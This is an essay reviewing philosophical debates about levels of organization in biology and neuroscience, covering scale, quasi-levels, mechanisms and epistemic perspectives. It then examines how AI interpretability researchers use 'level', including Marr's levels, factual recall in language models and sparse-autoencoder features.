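The layers aren't *discrete*, because a thing on one supposed layer often has parts from several lower ones. They also aren't *universal*, because things on the same supposed layer, such as a whale and a yeast cell, have parts from different layers. Wimsatt had admitted that composition becomes disorderly in much of biology, but kept levels for the cases where it is orderly. Potochnik and McGill instead conclude that the idea of discrete levels fails and has encouraged a series of mistakes. Their examples refute any rule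 without exceptions, such as Oppenheim and Putnam's. They are weaker evidence against levels as a rule of thumb, which is how some later defenders treat them.

### The camouflaged fish

Philosophers say that higher-level properties *supervene* on lower-level ones, meaning that nothing can change at the higher level without some change at the lower. Potochnik and McGill accept this but deny that those lower-level properties all belong to a single level.

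They use camouflage as an example. Many animals hide with pigmented cells, while others rely on the shape of their bodies or on materials they find nearby. Philosophers call this *multiple realization*, since different lower-level properties can give rise to the same higher-level one. You can therefore know that an animal is camouflaged and still know little about what makes it so, or even how large the relevant parts are.

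Some fish in an Amazonian stream pass for fallen leaves on the stream bed. Their camouflage depends on their shape, their lying on their sides, and the colors and arrangement of their pigmented cells. It also depends on leaf litter of the right size and color in the stream, and on predators that live in the water, are active by day and hunt by sight. Potochnik and McGill call this *complex realization*, meaning that even in a single case, the property depends on a jumble of other properties that nobody would naturally study as a group.

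Biologists care about many relational properties, including how well an organism survives and reproduces where it lives. The exceptions to the layered picture therefore aren't marginal, even if camouflage is an easy case because it is a relation between an animal and whoever is looking for it. The fish's weight would fit the picture much better.

Potochnik and McGill argue that, because of complex realization, reductionists and their opponents are both wrong to use supervenience to decide whether a higher-level or lower-level explanation is better. Reductionists say that we should explain higher-level facts by the lower-level facts they depend on. Their opponents reply that this would miss the pattern whenever the same higher-level property has many different bases. Both sides assume that a lower-level explanation describes the basis of what the higher-level explanation is about, but often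 it doesn't. A physiologist's account of pigmented cells may be an excellent lower-level explanation, but it omits the leaves and the predators, so it isn't an account of what makes the fish camouflaged.

### Why lower-level theories aren't automatically better supported

Many scientists and philosophers seem to assume that if a higher-level theory conflicts with a lower-level one, we should favor the lower-level one. Few defend this in print, but Potochnik and McGill think it is common in conversation. After McGill gave a seminar on macroecology, the study of ecological patterns over large areas, a prominent ecologist told him that work with no basis in population processes wasn't science.

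Potochnik and McGill find no general reason for the assumption. Models of physiology usually leave out interactions between species, such as competition, even though these help to produce the patterns that macroecologists study. Models in population genetics need a number for how strongly selection favors one gene variant over another. Researchers usually get this number by measuring a single component of fitness, such as how many offspring an animal raises until weaning. Although these models describe smaller things, they usually contain less ecological information about why a trait is useful than models that ignore genes and deal only with an organism's visible traits.

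They similarly point out that even if everything consists of physical stuff, it doesn't follow that the theories of physics cover everything. A theory in physics would cover sociological phenomena, for example, only if a very ambitious program of reduction succeeded. How properties depend on one another in the world may differ from how people's theories about them are related.

This doesn't show that higher-level theories are usually as good as lower-level ones. A particular lower-level theory may have far better evidence than a higher-level one. But scientists have to compare the evidence to find that out, because they can't tell from the size of the things a theory describes.

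### Causes of every size

The expectation that higher levels are more complex and slower comes from the idea that everything at one level happens through processes at the level below. Potochnik and McGill again borrow from Guttman to show how often this is false. One organism can affect another through a molecule, such as a pheromone, or through a cell, such as a sperm or egg. It can also eat the other organism, which involves most or all of its body. Larger things also influence smaller ones. Ecologists increasingly explain which species live in a place by migration from the surrounding region as well as by local competition.

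Larger systems needn't behave in more complex ways. The Lotka-Volterra equations describe the cycles of predators and prey with two fairly simple formulas, and they apply widely even though the individual animals do complicated things. Larger systems also aren't always slower. A population can die out suddenly, while a new complex of genes may take thousands of generations to evolve.

### Scale and quasi-levels

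Potochnik and McGill propose replacing levels with scale, by which they mean the extent in space or time that a set of observations covers.

Ecologists learned the importance of scale from the limits of their small experiments. In the 1970s and 1980s they emphasized experiments, most of which covered a few square meters at most. When asked, they justified this by analogy with physics, where small experiments often reveal what happens on a much larger scale. For example, Newton's laws describe both Galileo's balls rolling down ramps and the planetary orbits that Tycho Brahe recorded, which are about 11 orders of magnitude larger. In the 1990s, ecologists had to study large areas again to answer questions about conservation, and they found that different processes often mattered at that scale.

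The ecologist John Wiens described two bird species that compete for nesting sites but both prefer coniferous forest. At a scale of about 10 meters, competition dominates, so one species tends to be scarce where the other is common. At a scale of about 10 kilometers, the shared habitat preference dominates and the correlation reverses, so the two tend to be common in the same places.

*Quasi-levels* are ranges of scale that researchers distinguish, for a particular inquiry, by which causal processes dominate in each range. McGill's work on where birds live gives an example. At a scale of a few meters, whether a species is present is mostly a matter of chance. At a slightly larger scale, interactions with other species matter most. Habitat is the main factor over tens to hundreds of kilometers, and climate is the main factor over distances approaching the size of a continent. These are four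 quasi-levels for the question of where a species lives. Researchers studying a different question might need different boundaries or none at all.

Potochnik and McGill use a squirrel and an oak to show how their approach differs from ordinary levels. The traditional picture puts the two on the same level because both are individual organisms, even though the squirrel is about 0.1 meters tall and the oak about 10 meters. Whether that grouping is useful depends on what one wants to know.

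Suppose we ask why oaks produce their seeds in big bursts only in some years, a pattern called *masting*. One squirrel doesn't eat enough acorns to affect a tree's evolution, but a population of squirrels does. The gap between bursts has evolved to be roughly a squirrel's generation time, about two years, which greatly disrupts the squirrel population with little burden on the tree. The interaction here is between one tree and a whole population, which traditionally belong to different levels.

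If the question is how fast species move north as the climate warms, the difference in size between a squirrel and an oak no longer matters. They spread over similar distances, partly because squirrels carry the acorns, so for this question it makes sense to group them together.

Potochnik and McGill summarize the contrast in a table, which comes to this:

| | Classic levels | Quasi-levels |
|---|---|---|
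| Measure | Discrete | Continuous |
| Boundaries | The same everywhere | Relative to a domain |
| Basis | Composition | Causal processes |
| Causation | Only within a level | Between any scales |
| Change over time | Slower at higher levels | Independent of spatial scale |

People's interests affect whether they draw a line between an oak and a squirrel, but not how much larger the oak is. Even the decision to draw a line isn't arbitrary, because it also depends on how the causes under study behave.

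A biologist who knows something's classic level is supposed to know where to look for its causes, whereas a biologist using quasi-levels has to find the causes first. There may still be patterns to discover. For example, organisms tend to compete with others of about their own size, eat organisms about ten times smaller, and catch infections from organisms a hundred to a thousand times smaller. But influences are possible between any two scales. Whether the oaks in one wood can adapt to the local squirrels depends partly on genes arriving from oaks in many other regions, which may swamp the local effect.

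As for change over time, processes that cover large areas often do take longer, but ecologists have to check this in each case.

Potochnik and McGill go a little too far when they call scale "fully independent" of part and whole, since a part can't be larger than the whole it belongs to. A more serious question is how much quasi-levels add. They resemble Wimsatt's peaks of regularity, but Wimsatt thought the peaks were part of the architecture of the world, whereas quasi-levels needn't mean anything outside the inquiry that produced them. Researchers have to work out which causes dominate where before they can draw the boundaries between quasi-levels, so the boundaries can't help them find those causes. Potochnik has since acknowledged that one might wonder what is gained beyond recognizing that causes vary with scale. That recognition may be enough, though, since it would have helped the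 ecologists who studied only small plots.

### Six orderings that don't line up

In 2021 Potochnik returned to the subject with a broader argument. Potochnik, in *Our World Isn’t Organized into Levels*, lists six relations that people have used to define levels:

- part-whole composition
- mechanistic composition, which relates a mechanism to its working components
- spatial scale
- temporal scale
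- realization, as when some movement of electrons counts as a payment
- abstraction, or how much detail a description leaves out.

Potochnik argues that these overlap only haphazardly, although people tend to assume that whatever is higher in one sense is higher in the others. An elephant and a particle of waste are parts of the same ecosystem, although they differ enormously in size. The solder in one joint of an old lead water pipe deforms very slowly, but when enough joints have deformed, the entire system may fail all at once, so a small event can take longer than a large one. A payment can be realized by a stack of dollar bills or by moving electrons, so realization doesn't follow size. The camouflaged fish shows that it doesn't follow composition either.

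Unlike the other five, abstraction is a property of representations, not of the things they represent. A description of a large thing leaves out much about its parts, but a description of a few neighboring particles also leaves out a great deal, including how those particles relate to anything large. A description of something larger need not be more abstract, since one can describe an ecosystem in great detail and a molecule only sketchily. So when somebody says that an account is "at a higher level", they may mean that it concerns something bigger, or only that it leaves out more detail.

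If the six relations don't always coincide, levels might still be based on just one of them, but Potochnik thinks that none of the six meets the three conditions she sets for this. The chosen relation should let us compare the levels of different things, the resulting levels should roughly match what people usually mean by the term, and the relation's advocates should give up any implications that it doesn't support.

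Composition doesn't give a workable way to compare the levels of different things. A sodium ion and a liver can both be parts of the same elephant. If all of a thing's parts are one level below it, the ion and the liver are on the same level. Other sodium ions would then be on different levels depending on what they are parts of, and an ion could change its level just by moving. To avoid this, we could count only some parts as one level down, for instance by requiring that wholes on the same level have the same kinds of parts. But many multicellular organisms have no organs, so the next level below multicellular organisms would have to be cells, and organs and tissues would drop out of the hierarchy. Potochnik draws on Eronen's argument that levels of mechanisms have much the same problem.

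She says that composition gives us *nests* rather than levels. A cell is inside a liver and the liver is inside an elephant, but we have no basis for lining up this series with the series inside an oak.

The same is true of other relations on her list. The philosopher James DiFrisco has proposed ordering biological processes by how fast they run, and he accepts that a rate is meaningful only relative to other rates in the same local system. Abstraction has this problem too. One can make a rough description of a cell more specific by adding either its chemistry or its shape and position. Both results are less abstract than the original, but there may be no answer to which of the two is more abstract.

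Potochnik's claim that every relation fails at comparison is too strong for size, since an acorn's size can be compared with that of anything else in the universe. But size has no natural divisions. When researchers add divisions by looking at which causes dominate, the resulting quasi-levels are only local, because they don't carry over from one question to another. Size therefore supports her conclusion, but for a different reason from the one that applies to composition.

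She also considers taking levels from a particular scientific theory. Some biologists and philosophers base them on the major transitions in evolution, when simpler living things combined into more complex ones. This puts bacteria on the same level as organelles, such as mitochondria, and single-celled organisms with a nucleus on the same level as the cells of an animal. This scheme may be useful for studying evolution, but it leaves out tissues and organs, which biologists need when they study how an embryo develops. Herbert Simon also emphasized evolved levels, but he counted tissues and organs among them.

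Potochnik allows that levels may work in some small areas. The best candidate is protein structure, for which the philosopher Alan Love has defended a local notion of levels. Biochemists distinguish four levels, and the structure is uniform enough that they can compare one protein with another. But Potochnik thinks we can't infer anything about the rest of biology from such cases.

### Levels as a heuristic

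Daniel Brooks, a philosopher of biology, has been the most persistent critic of the skeptics. In 2017 he published a defense of levels with the subtitle *Layer Cakes and Guilt by Association*. "Layer cake" is the usual nickname for Oppenheim and Putnam's picture. In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Brooks and Eronen bring the charge of guilt by association against Potochnik in particular. They argue that she takes the idea of levels to imply universal composition, uniform relations and completely discrete layers, and that few people now believe in levels of that sort. They add that biologists often know their levels have exceptions.

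The charge is partly fair. The examples of uneven composition mostly count against a strict view that few philosophers defend. But Potochnik and McGill found this view in one of the first figures of a popular textbook and in the work of ecologists, one of whom wrote in 2008 about a "pyramid of life", as well as in old philosophy. The charge also doesn't apply to most of Potochnik's 2021 argument, which deals with precise and local accounts of levels, including levels of mechanisms.

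In 2018, Brooks and Eronen proposed treating levels as a *heuristic*, a rough guide that helps in many cases and fails in others. On their account, levels help researchers decide which details of a system to describe, and help them take a system apart and then relate the parts back to the whole. Researchers can also use levels to find somewhere else to look when an inquiry gets stuck, as systems biologists did when they turned from single molecules to the dynamics of whole systems. Eronen later added the rough idea that similar things consist of similar things. For instance, proteins and genes are both long molecules made from small repeated units, which are amino acids in proteins and nucleotides in genes.

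This position is softer than Eronen's earlier one. In 2015 he wanted people who talk about levels to say whether they mean composition or scale. Three years later he and Brooks described the word's ambiguity as "vital to the flexibility" of the concept. A biologist would have trouble following both pieces of advice at once, though they don't contradict each other outright, because a heuristic can be useful without being accurate and Eronen had never wanted to ban the word.

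Potochnik has four objections. The most important is that researchers don't seem to need the concept of levels. They need to know about a system's composition to take it apart and study how its parts contribute, but they don't need to sort the parts into levels. They can also resist reductionism, or try new methods, without supposing that nature has levels. She contrasts the concept of levels with that of the gene. "Gene" is ambiguous too, since it may refer to a stretch of DNA or to whatever hereditary factor underlies a trait, but in one form or another the concept has been central to a lot of successful research.

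She also worries that people will forget the heuristic is only a heuristic. Scientists and philosophers have repeatedly confused one kind of level with another and taken levels for a literal feature of the world, as Simon did with evolution and development. Recommending a deliberately vague concept seems likely to lead to more of these mistakes.

Potochnik also objects that levels may be misleading in general. Defenders of levels point to well-ordered systems whose parts work largely on their own. She is more struck by how often outside influences shape what happens locally, and by how much the behavior of components varies. She admits she is an outlier, and ends by asking for reasons to think large parts of the world are hierarchical. This is more an impression than an argument, though it does put the burden of proof on the defenders.

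Finally, Potochnik suspects that levels have kept people from trying other heuristics. One might think of nature as a network, which would make distant influences less surprising, or sort phenomena by whether they depend on scale and, separately, by whether they depend on composition. A textbook organized by the scales at which different influences dominate would probably train biologists differently. But she gives no case in which talk of levels clearly delayed a discovery. She and McGill blame ecology's years of small-plot studies on the enthusiasm for experiments and the analogy with physics, rather than on talk of levels.

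Brooks and Eronen have a possible answer to the objection about value. Scientists may not know at the start of an inquiry whether composition or scale will matter, so a vague word that covers both could be useful then. If so, the word should become less useful as the inquiry goes on. That would be compatible with Potochnik's advice to investigate whether a given domain has levels instead of presuming that it does.

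### Kästner's epistemic perspectives

Scale and composition are features of the things scientists study. Kästner, who has since written with Crook about explaining AI systems, starts instead with the scientists. In *Integrating mechanistic explanations through epistemic perspectives* (2018), she argues that levels of mechanisms can't be used to combine observations from different fields into a single explanation, which is one of the main purposes their advocates gave them.

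Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, traces her complaint to the familiar problem that local relations of composition don't settle what is on the same level. This would matter for combining results. An anatomist, an electrophysiologist and a psychologist may each have observed something in the same animal. To assign their observations to levels of one mechanism, they first have to know which of the observed things are components of which others. But this is a large part of what they hoped to learn by combining the observations.

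Kästner suggests comparing the *epistemic perspectives* from which researchers made the observations. The idea owes a good deal to the philosopher Ronald Giere, who compared scientific models to maps. A map always shows a real place, but it shows only some of its features, and which ones depends on what the map is for. According to Oleksowicz, Kästner describes a perspective along five dimensions:

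- *resolution*, the scale in space or time at which it shows things
- *specificity*, the kinds of things it can detect
- *point of view*, the theories and classifications that researchers take for granted
- *sensitivity*, the particular factors it responds to
- *scope*, the portion or aspect of a phenomenon that the methods allow researchers to investigate.

Craver's example of spatial memory illustrates how this might work. Suppose one group records the firing of single hippocampal cells while a rat explores a maze, and another measures the calcium entering a synapse in a slice of hippocampus. The methods differ in resolution, since one group follows whole cells for minutes and the other follows a single synapse for fractions of a second. They also differ in specificity, because an electrode that detects firing doesn't detect calcium. The first group interprets its results with a theory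 about maps of space, the second with a theory about how synapses change. The first recording is sensitive to where the rat is, and the second to how much magnesium surrounds the cell. Only the first has the animal's behavior within its scope.

Described this way, the two observations are compatible, and it is clearer how they might fit together. Both concern cells of the same type, and the synapse is small enough to be part of such a cell. If the results differ, that might be due to a difference in sensitivity rather than a disagreement about the facts. The comparison also shows the need for an experiment whose scope includes both the receptor and the behaving animal. The 1996 gene-deletion experiments on mice had that scope.

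Kästner says that once researchers have worked out how their perspectives are related, they can tell whether two things are at "the same level", and whether one thing causes another or is part of what makes it up. She goes further than Craver, who now thinks there is no useful answer to whether two things share a level.

Most of the difficulty is in working out those relations. An observation with finer resolution than another doesn't necessarily show a component of what the other shows. It might show a cause, or something unrelated that happens to be small. In the example, the evidence that the receptor matters to the map came from deleting a gene, and the five dimensions described that experiment. The dimensions also don't produce a single ordering, because one perspective can have both finer resolution and a wider scope than another. Kästner would probably accept this, since she thinks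 that how to describe and distinguish perspectives is mainly an empirical question. Her proposal is therefore more convincing as a checklist for comparing results from different methods than as a way to recover levels.

Kästner holds that different models can capture different aspects of something real, so adopting a perspective need not make everything subjective. Oleksowicz, who is sympathetic to Kästner, gives the example of arteries and veins, which belong to the cardiovascular system but also take part in respiration. How we divide up the body depends on what we are trying to explain, but the blood vessels are real however we divide it.

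### Can levels be real if functions depend on perspective?

Joe Dewhurst and Alistair Isaac doubt that perspectives can be combined with realism so easily. In *Mechanism Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* (2020), they address people who hold both that a mechanism really does have a hierarchy of levels, at least locally, and that a thing's function depends on the perspective of whoever is explaining it. They attribute both views to Craver.

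Their argument starts from how scientists identify a mechanism. Galen, the ancient physician, thought that the heart's function was to separate clean blood from waste-carrying blood, and so he took its central wall to be a filter. William Harvey saw that the heart is a pump, and picked out the muscles instead. Before scientists can decide which parts of the heart are components, and which of its effects are irrelevant (its sound, for example), they need some idea of what it is for. The argument then goes as follows:

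1. By assigning a function, scientists determine which causal interactions belong to the mechanism.
2. According to Craver and Bechtel, causes act only within a level. So things that interact in the relevant way are on the same level.
3. Once one level is in place, scientists find the others by looking at what its members are made of and what they make up.
4. So if functions depend on perspective, levels do too.

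Dewhurst and Isaac think the perspectives don't all agree on one hierarchy, and give an example from neuroscience. Neurons usually influence each other at synapses. The two cells at a synapse interact, so they are on the same level. But neurons can also affect each other through *ephaptic coupling*, in which a group of neurons generates an electromagnetic field that alters the firing of another neuron. Dewhurst and Isaac take the field to be one level above the group that generates it. Since the field acts on the other neuron, the field and that neuron must be on the same level. If a cell in the group also sends signals to that neuron across a synapse, the two cells are on the same level according to the synaptic explanation, but the sending cell is one level below the receiving cell according to the ephaptic explanation.

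In the published version of the paper, Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, drop the emphasis on perspectives and argue that the problem arises even within one explanation. They also state precisely what a local hierarchy requires. Let the *family* of a thing $x$, written $F_x$, be everything connected to $x$ by a chain of composition, whether upward or downward. Let its *peer group*, written $[x]$, be everything connected to $x$ by a chain of relevant causal interactions. In a hierarchy of levels, nothing can be in both:

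$$F_x \cap [x] = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } x$$

Let $p$ be the sending neuron, $q$ the receiving neuron and $E$ the field. Since $p$ helps make up the field, $p$ is in $F_E$. The field acts on $q$, and $p$ also interacts with $q$ through the synapse, so a chain of interactions connects $E$ to $p$. This puts $p$ in $[E]$ as well, which breaks the rule.

The counterexample works only if both chains concern the same function. Dewhurst and Isaac describe a surgeon who talks to a patient while operating on the patient's brain. The two brains seem to be on the same level in the conversation but on very different levels in the surgery, where one guides the scalpel and the other is under it. Conversation and surgery are different functions, so a believer in local hierarchies can give each its own levels. Ephaptic coupling is a problem for that view only if it contributes to the brain's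 normal computation alongside synapses. The counterexample would fail if the coupling mattered only in diseases such as trigeminal neuralgia. There is some evidence that it contributes to normal computation. It affects the timing of neurons' firing, and in 2019 Chiang and colleagues saw slow waves of activity spread through hippocampal tissue that they had cut to rule out transmission by synapses.

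There are two further ways to resist it. One is to say that neurons cause the field, as a lamp causes the light in a room, and are not components of it. Then nothing in the example is above anything else. The other is to reject peer groups. Craver no longer thinks that things which interact must share a level, and requires only that a whole not act on its own components. Dewhurst and Isaac doubt that a weaker rule about direct components and direct interactions would avoid the problem, but it does unless $q$ is one of the neurons generating the field. If $q$ is one of them, which they think is possible, the field acts on one of its own components and even the weaker rule fails.

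Dewhurst and Isaac anticipate that some mechanists will settle for composition alone. They object that this kind of realism can't distinguish a mechanism from any other collection of causes and parts. Eronen would presumably not mind, since he never thought that levels made something a mechanism.

The argument threatens Kästner's view less than Craver's. According to Dewhurst and Isaac, she calls her view "metaphysically neutral", which suggests that anyone can adopt it and remain a full realist about mechanisms. If they are right, realists who think each mechanism has a unique hierarchy can't do that. But Kästner already wanted to do without compositional levels, and the argument doesn't make components or causal interactions any less real. Dewhurst and Isaac disagree about what to do next. One of them accepts that functions depend on perspective and is looking for some weaker structure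 to be a realist about, while the other would rather keep the hierarchy and is looking for an account on which functions are real.

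## What do interpretability researchers mean by "level"?

Interpretability researchers use "level" in at least five ways. Some of these have nothing to do with parts and wholes, so an argument against levels of organization may not apply to them. Three questions that Craver used to compare levels of size with levels of mechanisms help distinguish the five. He calls them the relata question (what kinds of things are we ranking?), the relations question (what puts two of them at different levels?) and the placement question (what puts two of them at the same level?).

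A simple example of levels is the ranking of students in American high schools. A senior is above a junior because she is a year further on, and two juniors share a level because both are in their third year. In neuroscience, people rank causes, descriptions, developmental stages, techniques, theories and much else, and Craver thinks confusion starts when they assume that each ranking works like the others. In *Defending Levels*, a 2022 talk, he recommended asking what is being ranked, what puts one item above another, and what puts two items at the same level. He presented these questions as a way to tell which sense of "level" someone is using, and as a better response to the ambiguity than giving up on levels.

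| Use of "level" | Items | What makes one higher | What puts two on the same level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marr's levels of analysis | Descriptions of one system | The lower one realizes it | They answer the same question |
| Levels of mechanism | Activities of a mechanism and its components | The lower one is a component of it | Nothing useful |
| Levels of abstraction | Models of one network | It leaves out detail that the lower one includes | Nothing general |
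| Depth | Layers, or the features in them | It comes later, or represents something more abstract | The same layer number |
| Fineness of features | Features | It covers more cases | No agreed rule |

Craver gives the answers for levels of mechanism and most of the answers for Marr's levels. The rest follow from how researchers use the word "level".

### Marr's levels of analysis

David Marr, who built computational models of vision, thought that neuroscientists were learning a lot about individual parts of the brain without getting much closer to understanding how it works. In *Vision* (1982), he distinguished three levels at which one can study anything that processes information. At the computational level, researchers ask what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, they ask what representations it uses and what steps it takes. At the implementation level, they ask what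 physically carries out those steps.

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the levels with a cash register. The register computes sums. It could represent the numbers in decimal, binary or Roman numerals, and if it uses decimals, it can add the last digits first and carry. Either gears or silicon could carry out those steps.

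He and colleagues use the three levels to organize a catalogue of methods that interpretability could borrow from neuroscience. They think researchers have concentrated on implementation, made a start on algorithms, and mostly neglected the computational level. On deception, for instance, there is more work on which parts of a model are involved than on what would count as a model lying. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, use Marr's levels to divide the work between prompting a model and studying its internals. They think prompting experiments are best at showing what a model does and why, studying its internals is best at showing the implementation, and both can reveal algorithms.

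The other framework built on Marr comes from *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024). The paper works through one task in detail, *factual recall*, as when a language model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

At the computational level, Vilas and colleagues define a fact as a triple $(S, R, A)$ of a subject, a relation and an attribute, such as (France, capital, Paris). Given a fixed set of facts $\mathcal{D}$, the task is to complete a triple $(S, R, \bot)$, where $\bot$ marks the blank, so that the result is in $\mathcal{D}$. They suggest that a model would do this because people expect true answers from a chatbot, which encourages factual recall.

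That answer fits GPT-2 small less well, because OpenAI trained it only to predict text. Suppose people often write that the capital of Australia is Sydney. A model that completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" has failed at recalling facts, but it may have done well at predicting text. Someone has to decide which task to judge the model by before calling the answer a mistake.

At the algorithmic level, Vilas and colleagues propose a candidate procedure inspired by Chughtai and colleagues (2023). The model scores every word in its vocabulary by how strongly it goes with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together. It then combines the scores and picks the highest-scoring word. In a toy case, suppose the subject "France" adds 2 to the scores of "Paris" and "Lyon", while the relation "capital" adds 2 to "Paris" and "Berlin". If the model adds the scores, "Paris" gets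 4 and the other two get 2 each.

A different algorithm could give the same answer, for example by finding France and then looking up its capital. This happens in real networks. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer trained on clock arithmetic had turned addition into rotation around a circle. Zhong and colleagues (2023) then found that networks can learn more than one procedure for the same sums.

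Vilas and colleagues add a level of *primitives* between algorithm and implementation. Primitives are the basic operations from which a system builds its algorithms. This addition revives part of an earlier four-level scheme that Marr published with Tomaso Poggio in 1976. Vilas and colleagues' candidate primitive for factual recall is a key-value memory, a set of paired vectors. In each pair, the key detects a pattern in the input and the value supplies the information associated with that pattern.

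At the implementation level, the MLP blocks could serve as such memories, with a neuron's input weights as the key and the vector it adds to the residual stream as the value. If so, researchers should find some neurons in the middle layers that respond strongly to "France" and whose output raises the scores of words associated with France. Vilas and colleagues add that this prediction should differ from what one would expect of an untrained network, since otherwise it isn't much of a test.

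Vilas and colleagues think that skipping some of these questions has already misled researchers. Earlier work had located factual information in the middle MLP layers of a GPT model, which suggested that changing a fact would require editing those layers. Hase and colleagues found that editing other layers can also change a fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the earlier researchers had given the layers a role without spelling out, step by step, how the model produces its answer. This is plausible, but they don't test it.

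### Three questions about one system

Craver classes Marr's levels as levels of *realization*, meaning that they are different ways of describing the same system as a whole. The hardware realizes the algorithm, and in the right context the algorithm realizes the computation, but neurons don't compose an algorithm in the way that cells compose a liver.

The context matters because changing it can change the computation while leaving the machine as it was. Craver's example is a machine that subtracts. Since

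$$\log a - \log b = \log \frac{a}{b}$$

the same machine divides if the numbers that people feed it are logarithms. Nobody has added a part for division, so it would be odd to look for the layer of the machine where the division is.

Another reason to treat the levels as questions is that we can ask all three about a part as easily as about the whole. Take the attention head in GPT-2 small that helps to continue repeated sequences. It raises the score of the token that came next last time. It finds that token using information that an earlier head left behind, and it uses its four matrices to find and copy the token. The whole model also has a computation, an algorithm and an implementation, so Marr's levels do not correspond to the division into parts and wholes. Vilas and colleagues similarly call levels of explanation, of abstraction and of physical organization "orthogonal".

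What counts as the implementation also depends on where we start. Vilas and colleagues treat the attention heads and MLP blocks as the implementation. Hamrick and Mohamed, who applied Marr's levels to machine learning in 2020, put the network's architecture at the algorithmic level and the hardware and software that run it at the implementation level. Both choices are reasonable, because an implementation can have its own implementation. An MLP block carries out the memory, and a chip carries out the MLP block by multiplying matrices.

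If the levels are layers, it is unclear which one a feature belongs to. Vilas and colleagues treat directions in activation space as one way to describe the implementation. But if a direction represents that the text is in French, it is also a representation, and Marr put representations at the algorithmic level. The problem disappears if we treat the levels as questions, because we can ask both what a direction represents and which activations make it up.

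### The mechanists' objection

Marr and Poggio called their levels "nearly independent", a claim that many philosophers who favor mechanistic explanation reject. In *The cognitive neuroscience revolution*, Boone and Piccinini (2015) oppose the traditional view that explanations in cognitive science are separate from explanations of mechanisms. They argue that cognitive neuroscience now combines computations, representations and neural structures in a single, fully mechanistic account.

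On this view, the procedure for factual recall describes what the network's parts do, with some of the detail left out. It therefore doesn't compete with a description of the parts, but it isn't independent of one either. If nothing in the network combines the scores for "France" and "capital", the network doesn't use that procedure, however well the procedure predicts its answers.

But questions can be distinct without being independent. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) are mechanists too, and they defend keeping all three of Marr's levels as different perspectives on a single mechanism. The computational perspective relates a mechanism to its surroundings, which requires looking beyond the mechanism itself. The same seems true of networks, since examining the weights alone wouldn't settle whether "Sydney" was a mistake.

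The two interpretability frameworks do not treat the levels as independent. Under both, researchers should use findings at one level to narrow the options at another. For instance, Vilas and colleagues point out that it makes no sense to credit a transformer with a computation its architecture can't perform. The objection therefore applies more to Marr and Poggio's original wording than to what these researchers propose.

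### Levels of mechanism and of abstraction

Some papers on interpretability also use Craver's own notion of levels. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanisms nested within mechanisms, and *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) applies the same idea to explainable AI (XAI) for image classifiers and language models.

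The items here are activities, and each ranking is relative to something the whole mechanism does. In Craver's example, a pool player's hair is part of the player but contributes nothing to the team's victory, whereas the muscles that move the cue do contribute. Similarly, an attention head may contribute to factual recall but not to continuing a repeated sequence. It is then at least one level below factual recall and has no rank relative to continuing the sequence. The familiar list of neuron, head, circuit and network is not yet a set of levels in this sense, because it includes only types of things and not the activities they contribute to.

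Levels of abstraction rank models or descriptions instead. Vilas and colleagues mention explanations of factual recall that describe what attention heads and MLP blocks do without referring to single neurons. They also note that neuroscientists studying how the brain divides speech into segments found it useful to ignore how the neurons are connected and study the rhythms of large groups of them.

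In that case, the more abstract description was also about something bigger, but Potochnik pointed out that abstraction and size don't always go together. For instance, a model of factual recall can include both a single neuron and the network's final answer.

The causal abstraction framework that Williams and colleagues cite makes "more abstract" precise by requiring that interventions on the detailed model match interventions on the simpler one. This requirement relates two particular models, but it doesn't determine when two simplified models are equally abstract. If one includes what each attention head does but leaves out positions in the text, and the other does the reverse, there may be no answer to whether they are equally abstract.

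### Depth and fineness

In a network that classifies images, the early layers typically respond to edges and lines. Rabiza describes the "higher layers" as capturing more complex and abstract shapes. Neuroscientists have long described vision in the same way. Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, call this arrangement a *processing hierarchy*. In the visual system, cells in area V1 respond to features such as edge orientation, later areas combine these into shapes and patterns of motion, and cells in the temporal cortex respond to categories such as faces.

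If "level" means depth, the placement question has an exact answer, since two heads in layer 5 are at the same level. But "higher" can mean either in a later layer or more abstract in what it represents, and later layers may not represent more abstract things. Burnston and Haueis describe how the order reverses when the brain controls movement, which starts from an abstract goal and ends with particular motions of the body. A language model also has to end with something concrete, the next token, so its last layers may represent less abstract things than its middle layers do. And because every layer of a transformer reads from the residual stream, a late head can use something as simple as a token's identity if the earlier layers have left it there.

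Some neuroscientists now also call a brain region higher in the hierarchy if it is more central, meaning roughly that it connects to more of the other regions. Burnston and Haueis found that researchers disagree about whether the central regions also have the most abstract representations, and seldom argue for their views. A transformer head in an early layer could be central in this sense if many later heads rely on it.

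Features also come in finer and coarser versions. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list. The researchers choose the list's length, and Williams and colleagues note that such choices affect how many features the method finds and how specific they are.

We can call one feature finer than another if it is active in only some of the cases where the other is active, as a feature for French legal documents is finer than one for French. That doesn't make it part of the coarser feature, just as being a poodle isn't part of being a dog. It is also unclear when two features are equally fine. Coming from the same list isn't enough, because one list could include features for French and for the Golden Gate Bridge, and neither is active in only a subset of the other's cases.

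### Sliding from one sense to another

He and colleagues argue that researchers should study behavior first at the computational level, because it emerges from the organization of many neurons. They cite Marr's advice that, to understand flight, one should begin with aerodynamics and not with feathers. They also argue that one should study flocking at the level of a group of birds, because nobody would discover a rule such as "steer to the average heading of your neighbors" by watching one bird.

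The advice about flight concerns which question to ask, but the advice about flocking concerns the size of the thing to study. The rule about neighbors is, if anything, an algorithm that each bird follows. Elsewhere, He and colleagues list behavior, the brain's wiring diagram, populations of neurons and single neurons as examples of levels of analysis, which again mixes Marr's questions with size. Mixing the two suggests that computational questions are about the whole network and implementation questions are about its smallest parts. Researchers who inferred this might never ask what a single attention head computes.

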